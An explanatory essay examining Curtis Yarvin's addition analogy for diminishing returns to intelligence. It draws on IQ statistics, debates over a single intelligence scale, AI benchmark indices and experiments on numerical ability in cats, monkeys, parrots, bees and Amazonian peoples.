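# Does intelligence have diminishing returns? The addition analogy and the dispute over how far minds can rise above ours

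## What is the addition analogy, and what would make it work?

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about how much such a mind could do that people cannot. Some expect it to outclass us as thoroughly as we outclass other animals. Others think that intelligence has diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of it adds less to what a mind can do, much as the tenth sack of fertiliser on a field raises the crop far less than the first. The dispute is mostly part of the debate over whether advanced AI could endanger humanity, since a mind only a little more effective than a clever person would seem a much smaller worry.

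Curtis Yarvin, an American blogger who long wrote as "Mencius Moldbug", uses an analogy about addition to argue that intelligence has diminishing returns. He gives a cat "an IQ of 14", his reader "an IQ of 140" and a superintelligence "an IQ of 14000". The reader understands addition "much better than the cat", he writes, but "the superintelligence does not understand addition much better than you."

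The passage comes from an essay on AI risk that Yarvin wrote in the first half of 2021. One of its sentences begins "It's 2021", and José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, linked to the essay that June, according to *Why so little AI risk on rationalist-adjacent blogs?*, a survey of bloggers posted on the forum LessWrong. The analogy has since spread mostly through quotation. Another LessWrong post, *What's the LW take on Curtis Yarvin's article about AI safety?*, quotes the lines about addition and little else. *Set Sail For Fail?*, a long essay that Ricón published on Nintil in August 2022, includes more of the surrounding reasoning.

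That reasoning starts from Yarvin's definition of intelligence as "the ability to sense useful patterns in apparently chaotic data". He argues that the simplest patterns are the most useful and the easiest to find, so any mind finds them first. Each increase in intelligence then reveals patterns that are harder to see and less useful, which he calls "a classic recipe for diminishing returns". He thinks a mind with an IQ of 140 has already found most of the easy patterns, and so has a mind with an IQ of 14.

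Yarvin returned to the subject twice in 2022 in his newsletter, Gray Mirror. In *Do not punch rationalists*, he calls the power of intelligence "sigmoidal", meaning that it follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then fast, then levelling off. In *The diminishing returns of intelligence*, he places the smartest people alive "close to the top of this curve". He thinks infinite intelligences would be "much more useful than these humans", but not useful enough to acquire the near-magical powers that people worried about AI attribute to them. He has separate arguments about what a mind cannot know without looking and how little it can make other people do. Rao (2021) shared his general attitude, complaining in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism* in June 2021 that clever people overestimate the cosmic importance of cleverness.

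Defenders of the opposing view hold that people stand low on a long scale of possible minds, and that the distance above us could be as great as the distance below. They think results keep rising sharply with intelligence well past the human level, so that some possible mind would be as far above us as we are above a cat. We can call this view the steep scale. Its best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who draws the distance from village idiot to Einstein as a short stretch of the scale. He and Nate Soares have since written a book predicting the end of life on Earth if AI companies succeed in building machines smarter than humans at everything. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* is about that book.

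### Two meanings of intelligence

The two camps do not always mean the same thing by "intelligence". *There is a fundamental link between prediction and intelligence* (2023) reprints a definition that 52 experts signed in 1994, which describes intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, grasping complex ideas and learning quickly. Ricón, on Nintil, prefers to define it by results, so that the more intelligent of two systems is the one that on average accomplishes more of its goals with the same time and resources.

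Yarvin's thesis is hard even to state using Ricón's definition. If being more intelligent means accomplishing more, then accomplishment can't level off while intelligence keeps rising, and at most one can dispute the units. The 1994 definition and Yarvin's own both separate the ability from what it achieves, and it makes sense to ask about returns only if the two are separate. So this report uses "intelligence" to mean the ability, and treats how much it benefits its owner as a separate question.

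### Why an IQ of 14,000 has no meaning

An IQ score ranks a person against other people. Testers give the same questions to a large sample, work out what share of the sample a given result beats, and convert that share into a position on a bell curve. By convention, they set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15. A score of 140 is therefore 2.67 standard deviations above the average, and about one person in 260 scores that high.

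An IQ of 14,000 would be about 927 standard deviations above the mean, since (14,000 − 100) ÷ 15 ≈ 927. On a true bell curve, the highest score among eight billion people would be about 195, so there would be nobody to rank in the remaining 13,800 or so points. An IQ of 14 would put the cat level with the lowest scorer among roughly 200 million humans, but that figure does not come from testing cats. Ratios between scores are meaningless too, because the scale's zero is set by convention, so a person with an IQ of 140 is not ten times as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 14.

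One can reply that this is pedantic. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, imagines a Speed Quotient on which the average runner scores 100 and the standard deviation is 15, as with IQ. Usain Bolt would score about 195 and a car "10,000 or something", and the car's score is legitimate even though no human could earn it.

The comparison is a good one, and it also shows that intelligence lacks a unit like metres per second, which measures speed without ranking runners. Suppose that one standard deviation among runners is a metre per second. A Speed Quotient of 10,000 then means 660 metres per second faster than the average runner, nearly twice the speed of sound, so the commenter's figure is too high for the car. We can't check the figure of 14,000 in the same way because we have no such unit for intelligence.

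The three numbers rank a cat below a person and a person below a superintelligence. They also suggest that the cat is a factor of ten below us and the superintelligence a factor of a hundred above. One could dispute whether even the order makes sense, but to consider the analogy on its own terms, I will assume that the numbers measure amounts of something real.

### Two curves

Suppose first that understanding grows as the base-10 logarithm of the score, x. Returns then diminish severely. Going from 14 to 15 adds 0.03 to understanding, and going from 14,000 to 14,001 adds about a thousandth as much. Yet understanding is 1.15 for the cat, 2.15 for the person and 4.15 for the superintelligence, so the superintelligence leads the person by twice as much as the person leads the cat. The logarithm rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in x, and Yarvin put two tenfold increases between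 the person and the superintelligence but only one between the cat and the person.

If understanding instead grows as x/(x + 14), it approaches 1 but never exceeds it. So 1 is a ceiling, a level of performance that no amount of intelligence can exceed, just as nobody can do better at sums than getting them all right. The cat's understanding is now 0.50, the person's 0.91 and the superintelligence's 0.999. The superintelligence's lead over us shrinks to 0.09, and a mind with an infinite score could add only another 0.001. This is the curve Yarvin wants. It is also his sigmoid, because it forms an S when plotted against the number of tenfold steps in the score rather than the raw score.

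This result depends mostly on the 14 in the formula, however. That number is the score at which a mind gets halfway to the ceiling, and here it is the cat's score. If it were 1,400, the curve would still have diminishing returns throughout and a ceiling at 1, but the superintelligence's lead over the person would be ten times the person's lead over the cat.

| Understanding at score x | Cat (14) | Person (140) | Superintelligence (14,000) | Person's lead over cat | Superintelligence's lead over person |
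|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log₁₀ x | 1.15 | 2.15 | 4.15 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| x/(x + 14) | 0.50 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| x/(x + 1,400) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.82 |

Yarvin's conclusion, then, requires a ceiling close above human intelligence. Showing that returns diminish, or that there is a ceiling somewhere, is not enough.

His argument from low-hanging fruit doesn't supply one. If it works, it shows that later patterns are worth less than earlier ones, but whether their total value has a limit depends on how fast the value falls. If the second pattern is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and the hundredth a hundredth, the total grows without limit as a mind finds more of them. If instead each pattern is worth half of the one before it, the first ten hold 99.9% of all the value there is. Both cases fit the low-hanging fruit argument. Yarvin comes nearest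 to choosing between them in Gray Mirror, where he writes that above the level of a very smart human "relatively few patterns will be left", given how much analysis our technological culture has already done. That is an empirical claim, which the low-hanging fruit argument can't settle.

The remark that a cat has already taken most of the fruit is also somewhat awkward, because everything people have and cats lack, including writing, medicine and rocketry, must then come from the smaller remainder. On the curve that suits Yarvin best, the distance from cat to person is 0.41. The 0.09 that remains above us is more than a fifth of that, which is not obviously small. Perhaps this is why he grants that infinite intelligences would be much more useful than we are.

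### Four separate claims

The idea of a superintelligence far above us combines four claims: that there is one scale of intelligence, that there is room above us on it, that performance keeps rising with intelligence, and that performance brings power. Someone can accept some of these claims and reject others, so people who argue over the analogy are often arguing about different things.

Yarvin assumes a single scale of intelligence when he gives all three minds a number, an assumption the psychologist Steven Pinker does not share. In a passage that Ricón quotes on Nintil, Pinker defines intelligence as the use of information to attain a goal in an environment, and infers that "there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments". If he is right, the gap between us and a superintelligence can't be called wide or narrow, because no single scale measures it. Ricón answers that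 systems can still differ in how many goals they can attain in one environment, such as the Earth in this century, and that this is all the generality anyone needs.

Yarvin also grants, at least for the sake of the analogy, that a mind could score 14,000, far above any human. A commenter on *What's the LW take on Curtis Yarvin's article about AI safety?* took him to believe that superintelligence can't exist, which is hard to reconcile with the lines under discussion. The physicist David Deutsch comes closest to denying that there is room above us. He argues that any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can emulate any other, so human brains can think whatever a machine can, subject only to limits of speed and memory that technology can even out. Ricón objects that "only" understates those limits, since no human plays Go as well as AlphaZero. A commenter on Astral Codex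 Ten argues that evolution is unlikely to have optimised us for most cognitive tasks, so the natural assumption is that something could beat every human at each of them, "probably by a lot".

The addition analogy is about rising performance. Someone could agree that a machine reasons faster and learns more quickly than any person, and still hold that its results on the tasks that matter would be barely better than ours. The two curves are rival guesses about how much better those results would be. Choosing between them requires looking at particular tasks, such as addition, the one Yarvin picked.

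Yarvin's conclusion that there is no AI risk is about power, and the connection between intelligence and power can fail in either direction. A brilliant mind may get nowhere because it lacks other things. The computer scientist Ramez Naam, whom Pinker cites, points out that an AI that designed a faster chip would still need factories, energy and materials from all over the world to make it. When one reader of The Argument imagined millions of digital Einsteins outsmarting humanity, another suggested looking at how the real Einstein fared in politics.

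Conversely, a machine might gain power without being much better than us at any single piece of thinking, and this possibility changed Ricón's mind. In 2021 he had recommended Yarvin's essay and said that diminishing returns was his own argument too. He explains in a comment on *Why so little AI risk on rationalist-adjacent blogs?* that he amended his post on 14 June 2022 to say that the essay does not show that there is no reason to worry. An AI would be fast and could run many copies of its work in parallel; he asks readers to picture the whole of Google working at a hundred times the pace, with no need for meetings. He still thought that intelligence has diminishing returns.

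## Can cats, people and machines be placed on one scale?

Yarvin put a cat, his reader and a superintelligence on one scale by giving each a number. Yudkowsky also puts minds on a line, but without numbers. The best-known version is in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences. He writes that we deal only with other humans in everyday life, so we picture a scale that runs from the village idiot to Einstein. He redraws it with the mouse, the chimp, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, and extends the line to the right.

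He places Einstein and the village idiot close together because their brains share a design. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and they differ at most by some genetic "engine tweaks". A chimpanzee's brain differs far more from theirs. He also argues that the scale extends far to the right of humans because the human brain is badly suited to intellectual work. Evolution shaped it for hunting deer and arguing over the meat, and people need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper.

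The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein "should be way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless, because he expected the right to hold Jupiter Brains, imaginary planet-sized computers he had known about since he was twelve. He admits that this is reasoning from fiction.

The two men may have had different axes in mind. Yudkowsky's measures how far apart two brains are in design. If Hofstadter was thinking of what the brains achieve, Einstein does belong a long way from the village idiot, and both drawings can be correct. That would seem to count against Yarvin, since a tiny change in design would have produced an enormous change in results.

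Katja Grace, a researcher at the AI Impacts project, argues in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) that similarity between brains does not imply that improvement is easy. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look almost identical, though some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. The slow ones have broken fuel tanks. An afternoon's work would fix one, because its makers have already done nearly all the design work for a fast car. A home-made car that matches the slowest car in the yard might still need two centuries of engineering to match the fastest, so its builder would be wrong to expect to catch up soon.

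Human brains may vary for the same reason. Harmful mutations appear in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually, so some brains will always be worse versions of the common design, even if the design itself is hard to improve. Grace gives the extreme example of a dead person's brain, which closely resembles a living one. AI became more capable than a dead person long ago, but nobody took that as a sign that it would soon surpass living people. One reader objected that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters most. Grace replied that this was her point, because similar structure is evidently not enough.

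She was arguing against the idea that AI will pass quickly through the human range, but her argument also removes a problem for Yarvin. If the village idiot has the same kind of mind as Einstein but with a defect, comparing the two shows how much is gained by repairing a faulty mind, so we can't use it to estimate how much anyone would gain by improving a mind that already works.

### How long machines took to cross the human range

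If people occupy a narrow band on the scale that matters to engineers, machines should cross it quickly. Scott Alexander described this prospect in "Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse", a 2017 post on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. In his example, an AI that reached the level of a chimp in 2030 might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. He had found this convincing until he saw Grace's data on how long machines had taken to cross the band in practice.

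In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), Grace dates the first chess program to play at beginner level to 1957 and the first with a higher rating than any human to 2006. She and her colleagues made similar estimates for Go, English draughts, the video game StarCraft and ImageNet, a large collection of pictures for programs to label.

| Task | Range crossed | Years |
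|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any human | About 49 |
| Go | Beginner to better than any human | More than 30 |
| English draughts | Beginner to about the level of the world champion | 33 to 38 |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 21 |
| Labelling pictures | Untrained person to trained person | 3 |

Some of the dates are uncertain. Grace took the earliest chess ratings from a graph whose sources she could not find. Four of the five tasks are games, and the one that isn't was by far the quickest. But the chess figures, at least, don't suggest that machines stall when they reach our level. The best program's rating rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 by July 2020.

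A commenter on Slate Star Codex suspected a selection effect, because we compare people and computers only at tasks where both have a chance. Nobody holds contests between them at compiling spreadsheets, for example. That explains why we so often find the two roughly level, but not why machines then take decades to get from poor human play to the best. Another commenter added that machines are more likely to be within the human range on a task at any given time if that range is wide. I think that is right, so the table probably overstates how long machines typically take to cross the range.

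Alexander tried several explanations for why machines can take so long to progress from the level of the worst humans to that of the best. One was that chess may make poor use of the brain's machinery. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her expensive gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She builds a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, which works but is very slow, and a bad chess player may be in a similar position. Driving is a problem for this explanation because it relies on seeing and steering, which brains do natively, yet in 2017 self-driving cars also seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.

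Alexander ended up taking Hofstadter's picture seriously. Suppose a "Zoological IQ" gave a mouse 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Humans would be so far above other animals that even damaged versions of the human design could span a wide range, and a steadily improving AI would spend most of its climb within the human range. Alexander noted that this isn't entirely reassuring. If evolution put humans so far ahead of chimps in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists, just as a hydrogen bomb can be made bigger by adding hydrogen.

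Recent language models have crossed parts of the human range much faster than chess programs did. In *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), researchers at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab compared models with nine tiers of people, from the average human to committees of experts. On tests of scientific knowledge, every model since 2023 ranked above the human tiers, though the researchers think these tests mostly reward breadth of recall. On long practical tasks such as software engineering, the best models were just reaching the level of skilled generalists at the end of August 2026, and on recent trends would pass the expert committees by mid-2027. On abstract puzzles, the best models had probably passed the average person, and the researchers expected them to pass the top human performers by mid-2028.

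The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and test, and in four of their ten statistical runs the best models scored below the average person on puzzles. Even so, if the main projection holds, models will take about two years to go from skilled generalist to top performer on puzzles, which is much faster than in chess but far from overnight. It is also hard to name a year when AI was at the level of the village idiot, because the same models beat experts on one kind of test and scored below ordinary people on another.

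### Is there a ladder at all?

Some writers think this unevenness shows that intelligence can't be placed on a single line. In the Wired article *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) challenges readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a cat, an octopus, a parrot and a blue whale. Nobody has a measurement that could rank them. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could match, but some of its other abilities are much weaker than ours. Kelly concludes that intelligence is a bundle of many abilities, each with its own scale, and that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He expects machines to beat us at many things, but doubts that any one machine will beat us at everything, because engineers always have to trade one strength against another.

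Kelly also asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" He argues that temperature, space and speed all have limits, so intelligence presumably has one too. Intelligence may have a limit, but Yarvin needs one close above us, and nothing in Kelly's argument places it there. The fastest sprinter, for example, is far below the speed of light. The question also fits poorly with Kelly's main claim that intelligence has many separate scales, because each scale would have its own maximum, and he says a squirrel is already above us on one of them.

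The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make a more careful case against a single scale. Like Pinker, they tie intelligence to goals and environments. There are countless possible goals and environments, so reducing intelligence to one number requires deciding how much each counts, and equally reasonable weightings could give the same system very different scores. They call the human pattern of strengths "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to remain "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, with occasional blunders that few people would make. They argue that an image program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, just as people have blind spots such as optical illusions. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine has the other abilities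 we would expect of a person with that score.

Suppose a machine scores 9 on one kind of task and 4 on another, while a person scores 5 on both. With equal weights the machine wins by 6.5 to 5, but if the first task gets less than a fifth of the weight, the person wins. If the machine improves to 6 on the second task, it ranks above the person whatever the weights, but its lead could still be anything from 1 point to 4, depending on the weights. The addition analogy compares the sizes of two leads, so a ranking alone isn't enough to support it.

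Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the objection in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website of their book. They agree that intelligence is not a simple quantity and that capabilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. But they point out that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and there is still "a clear and qualitative gap between us and the chimpanzees". A superintelligence, they argue, could likewise have many limitations and still be far more capable than us.

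I think this is a good answer to Kelly, because a mind needn't beat us at everything to outclass us. We outclass squirrels even though we can't match their memory for acorns. But the argument shows only that a similar gap could exist above us. Someone who doubts that there is much left to gain beyond human intelligence could accept all of this.

### The general factor

If intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities, as Kelly argues, he also has to explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in 1904. Psychologists call the common element the general factor, or *g*, and it typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores across a set of tests.

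AI models show something similar. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks (standard tests for AI) rank models. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For pairs in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, it was 0.68. Epoch notes in *Benchmark scores are well correlated* that some of this agreement is to be expected, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

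In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch looked for the weighted mix of benchmarks that accounted for the most variation among models. The best mix accounted for about half, and every benchmark counted positively towards it. The next best accounted for much less, and separated models that were good at agentic tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile. Anthropic's Claude models took the top five places on this second mix, hence the name "Claudiness".

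The main factor may reflect one underlying ability that lifts every score when it improves. Or developers may be working on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all, which would also make the scores rise together. Epoch's analyst took Claude's unusual profile as slight evidence for the second explanation. Other attempts to count the factors differ; according to the *ADELE technical blog*, one research team found three in 2023 and another researcher found only one that year.

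Epoch AI nevertheless combines the scores into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, α. A model's expected score on a benchmark is an S-shaped function of α(C − D), which equals 50% when the model's capability matches the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch estimates all these values together by finding the best fit to the known scores. It fixed the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the index has no maximum.

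The index predicts the scores of AI models well, but the Policy Lab's researchers found that it fails when people are included. Most people do almost perfectly on certain abstract puzzles and no better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, so no single number per test-taker can rank people and models correctly on both tests. The researchers needed four numbers, which predicted held-out scores far better than one did.

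Gregory Lewis offers a plausible explanation for this in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay from August 2026. One axis works for humans because human brains are much alike, and one works for language models for the same reason. The pattern weakens when either group takes the other's tests. He imagines a scientist who is a bat reporting that our species has "astonishing vision, but atrocious biosonar." So *g* doesn't provide Yarvin's scale, because it ranks people against other people, and his three minds belong to different groups.

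### Why the shape of the curve depends on the units

Even if everyone agreed on the order of minds, they could still disagree about how far apart to place them. Alexander ran into this problem when he looked for a real version of his Zoological IQ. He tried the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size and is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimps and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimp is bigger as a ratio (five times versus three), but the step from chimp to human is bigger as a difference (5 units versus 2). He didn't know which comparison to use.

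The choice of scale can decide whether returns seem to diminish. In *Performance Trends in AI* (2017), Sarah Constantin first wrote that progress in image recognition was slowing down, then corrected herself. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so its gains had to shrink. When she took the logarithm of the error rate instead, progress from 2010 to 2016 was roughly a straight line, apart from a jump in 2012. For example, if a program's accuracy rises from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, it gains 9 points and then only 0.9, but each step removes nine-tenths of the remaining errors.

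Lewis finds the same problem in the two most popular charts of AI progress. One shows Epoch's index rising in straight lines. The other shows exponential growth in the time horizon, as measured by the evaluation group METR. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Progress looks steady on the first chart and explosive on the second, but they are nearly the same chart with different labels on the vertical axis. When Epoch launched its index, 5 points on it corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

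Taking either set of labels literally leads to odd results. At a 50% success rate, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had 719 minutes. Lewis points out that if capability is proportional to minutes, that one update was a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined. On Epoch's index, the same update was worth 5 points, about a seventh of the rise from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the best model of June 2026. But the index's even spacing is also a modelling choice. On a benchmark with a steepness of 1, scores of 50%, 73% and 88% count as equally spaced because Epoch chose a particular S-shaped function, and other functions can fit the data just as well.

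Even the curve that suits Yarvin best is vulnerable to this. On x/(x + 14), the cat's understanding was 0.50, the person's 0.91 and the superintelligence's 0.999. If those figures are the share of sums each gets right, dividing the share right by the share wrong gives x/14, a straight line with no ceiling, on which the cat scores 1, the person 10 and the superintelligence 1,000. On both scales, the person gets one sum in 11 wrong and the superintelligence one in 1,001. Whether that is a small improvement or a hundredfold one depends on how much a mistake matters.

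The input has the same problem, since the logarithmic curve flattens when plotted against x but is a straight line when plotted against the number of tenfold steps in x. For a made-up score such as 14,000, neither scale is more correct. To say that returns diminish, we need an input we can measure without reference to intelligence, such as computing power, time or money.

Whether returns diminish may therefore depend on the input. According to Epoch AI, the best index score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Measured in index points, returns to time have not been diminishing, but returns to computing power probably have, because developers have been multiplying their computing power rather than adding fixed amounts. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, a firm believer in rapid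 progress, told Kelly much the same years earlier, saying that each new level of ability takes an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms. Researchers have since measured this relationship for language models and call the results scaling laws.

The apparent speed-up in 2024 is also open to doubt, since Epoch's figure for models without such reasoning is only 6 points a year. Lewis suspects that part of the difference comes from the tests. Many new benchmarks heavy on mathematics and coding arrived at about the same time, and they separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as the older benchmarks do. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch concludes that the acceleration is real but may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

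Lewis suggests that money may be the least bad measure of output. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so an AI that can do tasks twice as long might be worth about twice as much. But pay is not always proportional to physical performance, as his example of football shows. Zinedine Zidane did not run ten times as fast as a typical professional or kick the ball ten times as hard, but the best players can earn many times what ordinary professionals do, perhaps because the winners of a tournament take nearly all the rewards. The returns to footballing talent therefore look much larger when measured by pay than by speed.

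## Why do people understand addition so much better than cats?

Psychologists have tested what cats can do with numbers. In *Quantity discrimination in felines*, Pisa and Agrillo (2009) trained four pet cats to choose between two bowls. A sheet with two dots hung above one bowl and a sheet with three above the other. Two cats got food for choosing three dots, and the other two got food for choosing two. Over 100 trials each, the cats chose the correct bowl 76% of the time.

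But three dots cover more paper than two dots of the same size, so a cat could learn this without any notion of number. Pisa and Agrillo therefore changed the sizes so that the two dots covered as much area as the three. The average fell to 63%, which with only four cats is too close to 50% to rule out luck. Two cats, Nerina and Suesse, still scored 74% and 82%, while the others scored 46% and 61%. Pisa and Agrillo concluded that cats tend to go by area rather than number. The two successful cats must have used something else, possibly number or the total length of the dots' outlines.

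The experiment may also underestimate cats. In Grimm's *Can Cats Count?* (2011), Agrillo says they are very hard to motivate. The bowls were empty in the second stage, and he and Pisa had to throw out 30% of the planned trials because the cat took more than five minutes to reach a bowl. In *Continuous or discrete magnitudes?*, Solé Pi, Espino and colleagues (2025) used real food throughout and let 26 cats choose between two portions. The cats took the larger portion 66% of the time when the other was half its size. When the other was two-thirds its size, they took the larger one 59% of the time, which could have been chance. People picking the larger of two shapes on a screen, in the same proportions, were right at least 97% of the time. But the experimenters had explained the task to the people, which they couldn't do with the cats.

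None of these cats had to add anything, so Yarvin's claim that people understand addition much better than cats seems right. To find out why they do, we need to study animals that can attempt addition.

### Adding without counting

In *Basic Math in Monkeys and College Students*, Cantlon and Brannon (2007) gave the same addition test to two rhesus monkeys, Boxer and Feinstein, and 14 students at Duke University. A set of dots appeared on a touch screen, then a second set half a second later. The screen then showed two more sets, and the monkey or student had to touch the one with as many dots as the first two combined. The experimenters told the students not to count. The monkeys got a sip of Kool-Aid for correct answers, and the students got $10 for taking part.

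The students were right 94% of the time and the monkeys 76%, at about the same speed. The monkeys also scored 70% and 75% on sums they had never practised, where they got a drink whichever answer they chose. They did well even when the wrong answer was the better match in area, so they seem to have been using number, unlike most of the cats. However, the monkeys had about 14,000 practice trials before the new sums, while the students had at most five before their test.

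Both species made the same kind of mistakes because both were relying on the approximate number sense, the ability to judge roughly how many things there are without counting. Researchers have found it in fish, bears and human babies. Its accuracy depends on the ratio between the two numbers being compared, so telling 8 from 16 is as easy as telling 10 from 20, but telling 8 from 9 is much harder.

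Cantlon and Brannon used a model in which the brain represents each number as a bell curve centred on the true value, with a standard deviation of *w* times the number, so larger numbers are blurrier. In a simple version of the model, a creature that looks at sets of *n* and *m* dots and picks the one that seems larger is right with probability Φ(|*n* − *m*| ÷ *w*√(*n*² + *m*²)), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve below the point *z* standard deviations above its average. The best-fitting *w* was 0.45 for the monkeys and 0.22 for the students, so the students' sense of number was about twice as precise. The table applies the simple version to both, and to an imaginary mind ten times as precise as the students.

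| Chance of picking the larger set | 8 or 16 | 8 or 9 | 80 or 81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkeys (*w* = 0.45) | 84% | 57% | 51% |
| Students, without counting (*w* = 0.22) | 98% | 65% | 52% |
| Ten times as precise as the students (*w* = 0.022) | Over 99% | Over 99% | 66% |
| Anyone who counts correctly | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A child who counts carefully can tell 80 from 81 more reliably than the imaginary mind can. So our lead over monkeys is fairly modest when we estimate but enormous when we count. Most of that lead comes from using a different method, since no realistic improvement in the approximate number sense would let anyone add exactly.

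The method depends on the idea that adding one to any number gives a different number, the next one. The approximate sense lacks this idea. Izard, Pica and colleagues (2008), in *Exact Equality and Successor Function*, treat it as one of two key concepts on the way to understanding exact numbers. They think people have two ways of representing number without words, one approximate and one limited to small numbers. Someone who grasps the idea of a next number can count as far as they like and, with a rule for carrying, add numbers of any length.

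### Animals that may add exactly

A few animals have learned parts of this. Irene Pepperberg, a psychologist at Harvard, taught a grey parrot named Alex to say English number words. She later hid objects under two cups, showed him what was under each for two or three seconds, and asked for the total (Pepperberg 2020, in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*). Nobody had taught him to add. He was right almost 90% of the time for totals up to six, except that he always called five plus nothing "six". When he had 10 to 15 seconds to look, he got that one right every time, which suggests that he was counting and had needed more time. He later added numerals with totals of up to eight, and objects under three cups.

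Alex was only one parrot, and people have overestimated animals' abilities before. Beran (2008), in *The Evolutionary and Developmental Foundations of Mathematics*, describes Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic at the start of the 20th century but was picking up unintended cues from people. Hans answered by tapping his hoof, so he only had to notice when to stop. It would be harder to cue a parrot by accident, because it has to choose its answer from a large vocabulary and say it aloud.

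Alex took almost a year to learn to name the numerals 7 and 8, and then about two months to learn that 7 comes after 6 and 8 after 7. After that, he correctly named sets of seven and eight objects on the first attempt, although nobody had shown him which sets the new words went with. Pepperberg writes that no other animal has done this. Children do it at about four. They take years to learn what the first few number words mean, then realise that each word means one more than the word before it, so they no longer have to learn the numbers one at a time.

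The most surprising claim is that honeybees can add and subtract. In *Numerical cognition in honeybees enables addition and subtraction* (2019), Howard, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues trained 14 bees in a Y-shaped maze. Each bee first saw a picture of one, two, four or five shapes. If the shapes were blue, it had to fly to a second picture with one more shape, and if they were yellow, to one with one fewer. Right choices earned sugar water, and wrong ones bitter quinine. After 100 choices, the bees were tested without rewards on a new starting number, three. They chose correctly between 64% and 72% of the time in four tests, where guessing would have given 50%.

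Other researchers doubt that bees use number at all. MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021), in *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, trained 20 bees to prefer pictures with either more shapes or fewer. They then offered the bees a choice between a picture of three shapes and a picture of two, in which the two shapes had a longer total outline and were more spread out. The bees followed the outline and spread, and chose correctly by number only 37% of the time. A simulated network of nine neurons that did not use number reproduced the results of an earlier experiment in which bees had seemed to use it.

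MaBouDi and colleagues did not test adding, so their result casts doubt on Howard's without refuting it. One cue the bees might have used is spatial frequency, which is how often light and dark alternate across a picture. In *Stimuli that fit* (2026), a reply that Howard helped to write, Zanon, Vallortigara and colleagues recalculated spatial frequency to include the coarse patterns that bees rely on most, and concluded that it doesn't explain the bees' choices. The bees might still have used the outline or the spread, which also differed between MaBouDi's pictures. Whether bees can add is still an open question, and even Howard's side claims only that they can add or subtract one.

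### People without number words

Some people have few or no words for exact numbers, so psychologists can study how people who never learned to count handle quantities. The Mundurukú, who live in the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for numbers beyond five. In *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004) showed them two sets of dots going into a can and asked whether the total was more or less than a third set. According to Discover's *Counting Without Numbers*, the Mundurukú did almost as well as French speakers on tests like this, with sets of up to 80 dots.

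In the exact test, some dots went into the can, some came out, and the participant had to work out how many were left. The answer was always zero, one or two, so a shortage of words for large numbers could not have stopped anyone from giving it. Mundurukú adults, who could compare sets of dozens, began to fail when the starting number went above four or five, as in six minus four.

The Pirahã, another Amazonian people, have even fewer number words. In *Number as a cognitive technology* (2008), Frank, Everett and colleagues found that they had no word for any exact quantity, including one. The psychologist Peter Gordon had reported in 2004 that the Pirahã could match sets of more than about three objects only approximately. When Frank and colleagues repeated his tests, the Pirahã matched large sets perfectly as long as they could see the objects, but made mistakes when they had to remember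 the set, for example after the experimenter had hidden it. Frank and colleagues concluded that people can recognise that two sets are exactly equal without number words, and that the words are a technology for keeping track of a quantity when it is out of sight.

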